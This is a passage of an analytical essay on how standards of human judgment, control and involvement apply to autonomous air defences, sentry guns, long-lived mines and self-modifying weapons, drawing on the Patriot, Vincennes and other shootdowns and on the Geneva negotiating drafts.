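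Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, but Patriot operates lower, among friendly aircraft and airliners. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left crews too little time to manage each step themselves.

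### How much time a crew has

Suppose an anti-ship missile flies 4.5 metres above the waves at 300 metres a second, towards a ship whose radar stands 20 metres above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 27 kilometres away:

radar horizon in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × (√20 + √4.5) ≈ 27

At that speed the missile arrives 90 seconds later (27,000 ÷ 300). A gun that opens fire at two kilometres has 6.7 seconds to destroy it (2,000 ÷ 300). The crew therefore has about 83 seconds between the first possible sighting and the gun's first shot, or less if waves or bad weather delay the sighting. A missile three times as fast arrives in 30 seconds and leaves the gun just over two seconds to destroy it.

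Singapore objected to Ireland's clause, doubting that a human in air defence would have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully", according to the United Nations transcript. That doubt is correct for the last seven seconds. Bode and Watts report that several close-in weapons take only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, which is too short for anyone to examine the target and reconsider.

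But a ship may leave its gun in automatic mode for hours, much longer than one interception takes, and an officer who learns that a friendly helicopter is returning can switch the gun to manual long before the helicopter arrives. Even during an attack, 83 seconds is enough to hold fire if someone already knows that the contact is friendly, though it is of little use to someone who has only the symbol on the screen. Singapore's example is therefore a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but not against requiring that people be able to stop the system.

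Ballistic missiles can give more warning. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven minutes for another. But a crew sees only part of the flight and may have to deal with several missiles at once.

### Why supporters of all three words accept them

Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for meaningful human control, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Its reasons, which Bode and Watts quote, were that these systems work within tight limits in relatively controlled surroundings, that they target munitions rather than people, and that a human can override them. On similar grounds, the United States, which prefers the "judgment" standard, exempts most such defences from senior review.

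Britain's position is less clear. In 2014 a defence minister told the House of Commons that Phalanx was one of the few British weapons for which a human does not acquire the target, but that a human must still authorise its release. He could have meant that a human must authorise each burst of fire, or only the switch to automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence's later example of a ship firing at hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react fits only the second meaning.

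The Geneva characterization probably covers Phalanx in automatic mode. Close-in weapons can engage aircraft as well as missiles, and because the characterization uses the words "is capable of", it doesn't matter that a navy bought the gun to stop missiles. Governments therefore accept Phalanx as an autonomous weapon and do not rely on a definition that excludes it.

Only ICRAC's strict version of control rules out automatic mode altogether, because it requires time to deliberate on the nature of each target. Strict judgment allows automatic mode if the commander has a current picture of the air traffic and, where feasible, a way to stop the system, which is nearly always feasible on a crewed ship. Strict involvement also requires that qualified people have tested the criteria the software uses to recognise a threat. The lenient readings allow automatic mode under looser conditions.

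### Removing the conditions one at a time

Acceptance of automatic air defence seems to depend on four conditions: the targets are objects, the area is bounded, a crew is watching, and the crew can switch the system off. A destroyer using its gun in automatic mode during a war, far from any air route, meets all four.

**An unattended site.** Suppose an army puts the same gun on an uninhabited rock to protect a radar station, with no crew and no data link for switching it off. A strict control standard would bar this, and under the Pentagon's directive the gun would lose the exemption and need senior approval. A strict judgment standard would permit it for as long as the commander can vouch that the airspace is free of aircraft the gun must not hit, and would require a remote switch if one would work. The gun protects the station as well as it protected the ship during the seven seconds of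 an interception, but over several days a rescue helicopter may approach when nobody can switch the gun off.

**Civil air traffic nearby.** Suppose the gun is back on the destroyer, with its crew, and the ship enters a strait under an air route. If the software accepts only fast objects a few metres above the water, an airliner at 3,000 metres does not match and the risk barely changes. If the criteria are broad enough to include a descending aircraft, the crew may have a minute to recognise the airliner and stop the gun. A commander who knows this cannot honestly expect lawful results, so even a lenient "human judgment" standard forbids automatic mode with those criteria. The crew can still switch the gun off, but this protects airliners much less reliably than criteria that exclude them.

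A crewed enemy bomber is a military objective by nature, and the law permits killing its crew. But the reasons for automation are weaker than they are against missiles, because there is more time to decide. By the same formula, a jet at 3,000 metres comes over the radar horizon about 240 kilometres away and, at 250 metres a second, takes 16 minutes to arrive. Mistakes are also more serious, and they are more likely because friendly aircraft fly home every day and may look much like attackers on radar, whereas a ship's own side does not normally send missiles towards it.

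The most important condition is therefore that nothing innocent in the airspace resembles the target. Targeting missiles and keeping other traffic away both help to meet it. A crew that can switch the system off is valuable because the airspace may change, but it offers much weaker protection if innocent aircraft already match the target criteria.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

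The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives a chain of causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had limited information about other air traffic.

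The crew controlled the launch but had little basis for judging whether to fire. They had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command nevertheless found that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

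Commanders then tried to guarantee a second check before firing. As Hawley explains, they kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

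Because of the new safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in that war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the board thought the system's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, not airspace full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

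Even rare errors can make a warning untrustworthy. If, for example, the software had mistaken one in 10,000 of the 41,000 sorties for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. There were actually two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, but those were two of only 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. The US Army Research Laboratory described the 18 per cent rate as unacceptable. That rate is more useful than the per-sortie rate to an operator deciding whether to believe the symbol.

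The board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator oversight and control. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an earlier Army briefing had gone further, urging crews to run Patriot manually.

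After the second shootdown, the Air Force tightened human control by forbidding Patriot crews to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so the rule in effect put Patriot out of action. No more Iraqi missiles had to be intercepted, so the coalition never learned what harm the rule might have caused.

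### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz after the ship's captain decided to fire, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

The captain's ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how a crew member labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter after detecting a military identification signal, which may have come from another aircraft. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. Shortly before the captain fired, he heard that the airliner was losing altitude, but it was climbing.

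Aegis had collected accurate data throughout, but it could not determine an aircraft's type, which the investigation's endorsement called "a matter for human judgment". The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the threat, about three times as long as the 90 seconds in the sea-skimmer example. More time does not ensure better judgment if people are under fire and pass on wrong information.

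The investigators could not fully explain the altitude error. Bode and Watts point to the Aegis display. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so a sailor who looked up the old number might have seen a plane descending. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data but held fire because the airliner was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, doubted that the correct altitude alone would have changed the decision aboard Vincennes.

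None of the three standards, "judgment", "control" or "involvement", would have barred the crew's use of Aegis that day, because a person in the loop selected one aircraft and ordered the attack. The case is strong evidence that human approval is not enough to protect civilians, but only weak evidence against automatic firing, because the system did not fire by itself.

### More recent misidentifications

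Iran's air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data and could not reach his superiors. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think the short-range Tor-M1 system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner's flight would not have matched the software's profile of a cruise missile.

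In December 2024 a US Navy ship in the Red Sea shot down an American Super Hornet fighter after mistaking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aircrew ejected safely. The account does not establish how much the ship's software contributed.

The incident in the magazine's title happened on 2 March 2026. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15s during the war with Iran and that all six crew members had survived, according to Reuters' *Kuwait shoots down US jets in friendly fire incident* (2026). Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* describes reports that a Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a ground battery, fired the missiles. If so, a pilot made the mistake, and the incident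 is not evidence against automatic air defence.

### Has practice lowered the meaning of control?

Bode and Watts examined 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used, and studied four sets of accidents: the Vincennes, Flight 752, the Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. They argue that successive upgrades turned operators from active controllers into monitors, who must spot the machine's rare errors within seconds and without knowing how it reached its result. In their view, states have come to accept this reduced role as appropriate by continuing to use such systems, although none openly decided to.

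American law offers some support. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences use lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says officials think a similar requirement can be met by little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". Nigeria worried about this kind of nominal involvement in Geneva.

Bode and Watts make a good case that a person at the console may have little control, but the accidents are weaker evidence that control has generally declined. They chose these cases because something had gone wrong, and the cases do not show how often automatic systems worked as their crews intended, or whether crews using older manual systems made fewer mistakes. It is also unclear from public sources which mode some crews were using.

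The other interpretation is that these failures show a need for better training and equipment. After the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Patriot trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the software's classifications. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, citing ship defences that must react faster than people can. On this view, giving operators more decisions could lead to deaths.

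Hawley's experience gives reason to doubt that training alone is enough. He reports that Patriot courses have not become much longer, and he doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system. A general who asked about the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators must stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens, then make a correct decision within a minute.

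The two interpretations lead to different rules. Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators can abort an attack, understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and can scrutinise each targeting decision. Read literally, the demand for scrutiny would rule out automatic mode on a gun that reacts in six seconds, even far out at sea, and could leave the ship without a defence against the fastest missiles. Supporters of better training would keep automatic mode and try to make its supervisors more competent.

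The evidence best supports restrictions that rely less on either kind of supervision. Armies and navies could reserve automatic mode for missile attacks in airspace they have cleared, write narrow target criteria and give friendly aircraft safe routes home. Crews would still need to be able to switch the system off, but fewer lives would depend on their doing so in time. If Patriot's criteria had covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have, the system might not have identified the Tornado as a threat, and its crew would not have had to overrule a false warning.

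## Weapons that target people, stay active for months or change their own instructions

Automatic air defence is easiest to accept when its targets are missiles, its crew is nearby and its target criteria don't change after engineers write them. Guns that select people, mines that stay active for months after their crew has left, and machines that revise their own targets or limits each lack one of these features. These are the weapons most likely to be permitted by one standard and barred by another.

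### A sentry gun on the Korean border

In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a machine gun on a fixed mount, designed to guard the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Its cameras and heat sensors detect and follow people by day and night, and it has a speaker and microphone for demanding a password from intruders. According to some accounts, its software could also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

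Reports conflict on whether the gun could fire by itself. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum wrote in 2007 that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could decide to shoot, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a human should make that decision. In 2010, when the army was testing the gun on the border, a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that it could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Both accounts could be true if they describe different versions. No public evidence shows that an SGR-A1 ever shot at anyone on its own.

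The SGR-A1 is a remote-controlled gun, not an autonomous weapon, when a guard approves each shot. The automatic mode, in which a guard watches a screen and can stop the gun, is the harder case.

Few places suit this mode better than the border, because few people wander into a fenced and mined strip by accident. But in October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed it and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. On a heat camera he would have looked like a raider, and he would have matched even a perfect profile of an enemy soldier. IHL protects soldiers who clearly show that they are surrendering, but he needed a person there to recognise that he was doing so.

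A strict reading of "human control" bars the automatic mode, because a guard who sees a figure a second or two before the gun fires has no time to deliberate about that person. A strict reading of "human judgment" would limit the mode to something like a mass assault, when the commander has good reason to think that everyone in the strip is attacking. It would also require a stop command, which is easy to add to a gun connected by cable. A strict reading of "human involvement" would add tests of how reliably the software recognises surrender. The lenient readings allow the mode whenever the commander can honestly expect lawful results. He could hardly expect them on a quiet night if defectors sometimes cross.

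### Does a ban on targeting people follow from control?

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting the development and use of LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and of those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines such mines in nearly the same words. The ICRC's rule would bar the automatic mode outright. It would still allow the tank-hunting robot, even though its missile kills tank crews, because its target profile represents a tank.

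The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. They might kill civilians or wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers, and so could breach the rule against giving "no quarter". The ICRC also sees a risk that they would spread to law enforcement and other security work, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It fears that states and armed groups would acquire, modify or misuse them, as has happened with other weapons.

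The argument about combat comes close to deriving the ban from the requirement for control. A tank will still be a tank at the end of the robot's two hours, but a soldier can stop being a lawful target in the time it takes to drop a rifle. If no target profile can account for such changes, nobody can limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. A requirement to control effects would then prohibit the gun without a separate ban.

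That conclusion goes slightly too far. Defending a closed strip against a night assault, with a guard watching, seems a realistic use, and the commander could expect almost everyone in view to be an attacker. Some might be wounded or try to surrender, but human machine-gunners face the same problem and the law does not ban machine guns. The guard could also stop the gun when the assault collapsed. The ICRC does not base its case on control alone, since it describes the prohibitions it wants as "additional and complementary to existing IHL".

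Human Rights Watch also separated the two ideas in its comments on an earlier draft, asking for one prohibition on systems that target people and another on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Its reasons for the first included algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. The dignity argument does not depend on control, because a guard who could stop the gun at any moment would still be letting a machine select people by their heat. For the second prohibition, Human Rights Watch was willing to accept the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because it cared more about how the systems were characterized than which term was used.

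The two prohibitions would exclude different weapons. A ban on targeting people would exclude the SGR-A1's automatic mode, no matter how attentive the guard was, but would still allow a Harpy that nobody can recall. A strict standard of human control excludes both weapons. A state can also object to machines that select people without relying on the word "control". According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka told the GGE in September that identifying surrender takes subjective reasoning "that machines simply cannot perform", and gave this as a reason to put "judgment" first.

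The Pentagon's directive also treats weapons that target people as a special case, but it only requires an extra review. An SGR-A1 sentry gun in automatic mode would need senior approval even with a guard at the screen, and the reviewers could grant it. The ICRC's rule against autonomous weapons that target people would rule out approval. The two policies therefore differ on which weapons are acceptable, but the difference comes from an added rule, which a government could attach to a standard of "human judgment" as easily as to one of "human control".

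The conflicting reports about the gun's software would matter more under such a ban. The ICRC's text covers weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people, so a reviewer might have to reject the gun if its software contains an automatic mode, even if guards never switched the mode on. The three standards would mainly restrict how the guards used the gun.

States are unlikely to adopt the ban on targeting people soon. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* acknowledges this, though it calls the ban critical for protecting civilians. Human Rights Watch told the GGE in September 2026 that the ban could wait for treaty negotiations, but those negotiations did not follow. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a late proposal at the November Review Conference referred to an instrument "including prohibitions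 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and the phrase was gone from the text an hour and a half later. The group may still discuss the ban, but any one state can block it.

### A torpedo that waits for months

The American CAPTOR mine (short for "encapsulated torpedo") attacked submarines, which are nearly always military, but it raises a different difficulty because it could wait weeks or months for a target. A ship, submarine or aircraft laid the mine in deep water, where it anchored itself to the seabed and listened for submarines. It ignored surface ships. When its electronics detected what they classed as a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo that used its own sonar to home in on the target. The US Navy introduced CAPTOR in 1979 and retired it in the early 2000s. As with the Harpy, we assume that nobody could switch it off once it was armed.

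CAPTOR appears to fit the Geneva characterization, since it could select and engage a crewed submarine with no operator involved. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, so it would not cover CAPTOR.

A commander who lays the mine in January relies on at least three beliefs: that enemy submarines will use the passage, that friendly and neutral ones will not, and that the war will still be going on when a submarine arrives. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each week that one of these beliefs becomes false. The chance that the commander's judgment has failed after n weeks is then:

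1 − 0.98ⁿ

That chance rises to about 8 per cent after four weeks and 41 per cent after 26. A commander willing to accept a one-in-ten chance would have to set the mine to disarm itself after five weeks. In a strait where allied submarines often change their routes, the weekly chance might be 20 per cent, and the same commander would have to set it to disarm after about three days. A failed judgment leads to a wrongful attack only if the wrong submarine also comes past. The percentages are invented, but they show why no single time limit can be right for every case. A judgment covers an attack for as long as the facts behind it probably still hold, and the commander has to estimate that period before laying the mine.

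According to the United Nations transcript, the United States told the GGE that it appreciated the concern about long gaps between human judgments and a weapon's effects but saw practical difficulties in addressing it. These difficulties are severe under water, because seawater blocks most radio signals and a sound signal needs a sender within range. Still, harbour defenders have used mines wired to the shore since the nineteenth century, so whether a navy can recall its mines depends partly on what kind it chooses to build and where it lays them.

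The existing law on sea mines allows some to stay active for long periods. The 1907 Hague Convention requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour, but it sets no fixed deadline for anchored contact mines that become harmless if they break loose. Navies must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the anchored mines harmless "within a limited time". If they can no longer keep watch over the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. The convention also forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target, and this ban would apply to the torpedo inside CAPTOR.

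Its rules on mines cover only those that explode on contact. The San Remo Manual, in which lawyers and naval experts restated the law of naval warfare in 1994, applies similar principles to modern mines. It allows navies to lay mines only if the mines neutralise themselves once they break loose or the navy otherwise loses control over them. For an anchored mine that nobody can signal, "control" seems to mean that the mine stays where the navy put it and works as the navy expects, since the navy can hardly recall it. This is close to the lenient reading of control in Geneva.

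A strict reading of "human control" bars the CAPTOR mine because nobody can call it off when a ceasefire begins or an allied submarine changes course. Strict readings of "human judgment" and "human involvement" allow it only in passages and periods in which the commander's assessment will remain valid, with a means of recall where feasible. The strict reading of "human involvement" also requires engineers to have tested how well the mine distinguishes between submarines. The lenient readings allow the mine to wait for months if the commander has honest grounds to expect lawful results or, under "human control", enough knowledge to expect them.

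### Targets that remain military

The ICRC proposes limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as warships, because these keep their military status over the months a weapon may be active. Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use, provided that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by nature, a mountain pass by location, a ferry that the army plans to requisition by purpose, and a school that houses troops by use. The pass, the ferry and the school can each lose that status while a weapon is searching for targets. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time but had returned to purely civilian service before the strike.

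The limit would prevent that kind of mistake but not attacks on neutral or friendly forces. A neutral state's submarine is as military by nature as an enemy's, and so was the British Tornado that an American Patriot crew shot down in 2003. The limit would also forbid some militarily useful attacks that even a strict standard of judgment might permit, such as sending an autonomous weapon after army trucks on a road that only the army uses.

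The ICRC traces the proposal in the Geneva drafts back to May 2025. The December version from the GGE on LAWS recommended restricting these weapons to "military objects", which is not the usual legal term. It could have meant objects that are military by nature, or any object that the law allows forces to attack, in which case the restriction added nothing to existing law. Read literally, the draft would also have recommended against weapons that target people, since people are not objects. The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction, and on 1 September the ICRC asked the group to restore the stricter wording.

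The most likely reason for the removal is that the limit went beyond existing law, as the ICRC acknowledged, while several states would accept the measures only as ways of complying with that law. The American proposal in September, which shows the alternative they preferred, referred to directing a weapon's effects "against military objectives", without limiting these to objects that are military by nature, and to adjusting the types of target where appropriate. Under that wording, trucks, ferries and occupied schools could still be targets, subject to the ordinary rules on attacks.

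The words "judgment", "control" and "involvement" don't imply that a weapon may target only military objectives by nature. A person can exercise careful judgment about a truck, control a strike on it and take part at every stage of the weapon's life. If a government adopts that limit, the limit bars a weapon built only to find trucks, whichever of the three words the government also uses.

### Weapons that rewrite their instructions

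In the examples so far, people have at least known what each weapon would look for. Suppose instead that the tank-hunting robot detects trucks refuelling the tanks and adds trucks to its own target profile. The crew's judgment covered only tanks, so nobody has judged whether trucks should be targets.

The December draft would have had states ensure that a system could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Mission parameters are the settings that define a weapon's task, such as the robot's map and timer, and real-time learning changes the software while the weapon operates. Somebody would have had to decide which changes were too small to count as significant. The July draft, as Human Rights Watch summarised it, allowed only a human to change the system's "target and mission parameters", so it would clearly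 have covered the trucks.

By 1 September the clause ruled out substantial modifications unless a human had carried out or authorised them. Three military powers objected, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States called the clause problematic in both practice and law. Israel said that lawful updates may occur without human involvement at the time, within constraints that people have defined beforehand. It proposed forbidding only modifications that would violate IHL. China feared that the clause would require constant human control and leave no room for reliable authorisation in advance.

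Belgium had the opposite worry. The draft would have accepted authorisation from any human, so a weapon might propose a new mission to an employee of its manufacturer, who would then approve it. Belgium wanted the authorisation to come from "a human operating the system". For the robot, the proposals would have worked like this:

| Change | September draft | Israel's version | Belgium's version |
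|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives round a crater inside its square | Allowed, because the change is not substantial | Allowed | Allowed |
| It doubles its square or adds trucks by itself | Not allowed | Allowed if the change does not violate IHL | Not allowed |
| It adds trucks after the manufacturer's engineer approves | Allowed | Allowed if the change does not violate IHL | Not allowed |

Israel's version leaves a gap if no person judges whether trucks in that valley are lawful targets before the robot changes its profile, because the robot's software then in effect has to make that legal judgment. The GGE had agreed that legal duties bind people, not machines. Israel's point about constraints defined beforehand is much better. A crew could tell the robot before launch to move on to a second square if the first is empty, and the second square would then be one of the limits that people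 had set.

Türkiye read the clause this way on the last day of the talks, when it had become paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood it not to rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. This reading answers China's objection and weakens the clause only slightly, as long as the authorisation sets actual limits. If a human could authorise the robot to attack anything it calculated was useful to attack, the clause would have no effect.

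The clause probably survived in some form, because Human Rights Watch did not list it among the text cut from the adopted report. The group did list the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which matter most for weapons that learn. The ICRC had regarded these requirements as part of implementing the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Chile's remarks in the United Nations transcript of 3 September suggest that only explainability had been cut by then, so the other three would have been cut within about a day. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

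They may partly remain. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair later said that the measures for a weapon's life cycle rest on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects "can be understood". It seems hard to understand a weapon's effects without knowing what it might target next.

Many learning weapons would pose no problem under any standard if crews could lock the target profile before launch, because an army could use only the locked mode. All the strict readings bar a weapon whose learning nobody can switch off, since nobody has judged, tested or set limits on its new targets. The lenient reading of "control" also bars it, because even that reading requires a weapon to stay within the limits people gave it. The lenient readings of "judgment" and "involvement" might allow it if the square and the timer stayed fixed and the commander honestly expected the software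 to add only lawful targets.

Even when read leniently, "human judgment" and "human control" differ on weapons that can choose new kinds of target. A commander can act with good faith and care while trusting a machine to make that choice, but he cannot plausibly say that he controls which kinds it attacks. This difference has little effect on current American or British policy, because both governments already expect people to review changes to the kinds of target a weapon attacks. It would matter in a treaty that used the phrase the United States proposed in March, "good faith human judgement and care", without further requirements.

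### Does strict control alone bar CAPTOR?

The CAPTOR mine is the best case for thinking that the word "control", strictly read, bars a real weapon by itself. For a short search, one can argue that the attack begins at activation and that the crew was in control then. That is hard to believe of a mine laid in January that strikes in June, when the officer who ordered it laid may have left the navy. If he had ordered fifty mines laid across a strait in one night, he could call all the strikes that followed a single attack. Article 36 feared that human judgment would be diluted in this way. A person can be in control when the torpedo runs only if someone can still act on the mine. Strict control requires this even where it is infeasible, whereas strict judgment requires it only where it is feasible, so a navy could avoid the strict judgment requirement by buying a mine with no receiver.

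According to a proposal published by PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, weapons that select and kill targets without any meaningful human control can never comply with the law and are therefore already prohibited. "Never" is too strong if the claim covers the CAPTOR mine, which could lawfully sink an enemy submarine in the open ocean during a war. But if the mine's anchor, timer and choice of targets count as meaningful control, the proposal does not bar it.

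The better reply to the argument from strict control is that the June attack is wrong because nobody's judgment covers it any longer. Strict judgment therefore forbids it too, since the mine would have to disarm itself before the commander's assessment expired. The two standards then disagree only about mines with short lives, such as one that waits five weeks in a quiet passage while the assessment still holds. Strict control forbids that mine even though it will probably hit only what its commander intended, and the same reasoning would forbid ordinary anchored mines, which the law has allowed since 1907. A government that distrusts such forecasts could require a working receiver in every long-lived mine, whether the standard is "judgment", "control" or "involvement".

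This reply is right about the law and the choice of words, but requiring that a mine can be recalled still has a practical advantage. An inspector can check whether the mine has a receiver, whereas an outsider can seldom check an estimate of how long a judgment will remain valid. That estimate usually comes from the people who want to lay the mine.
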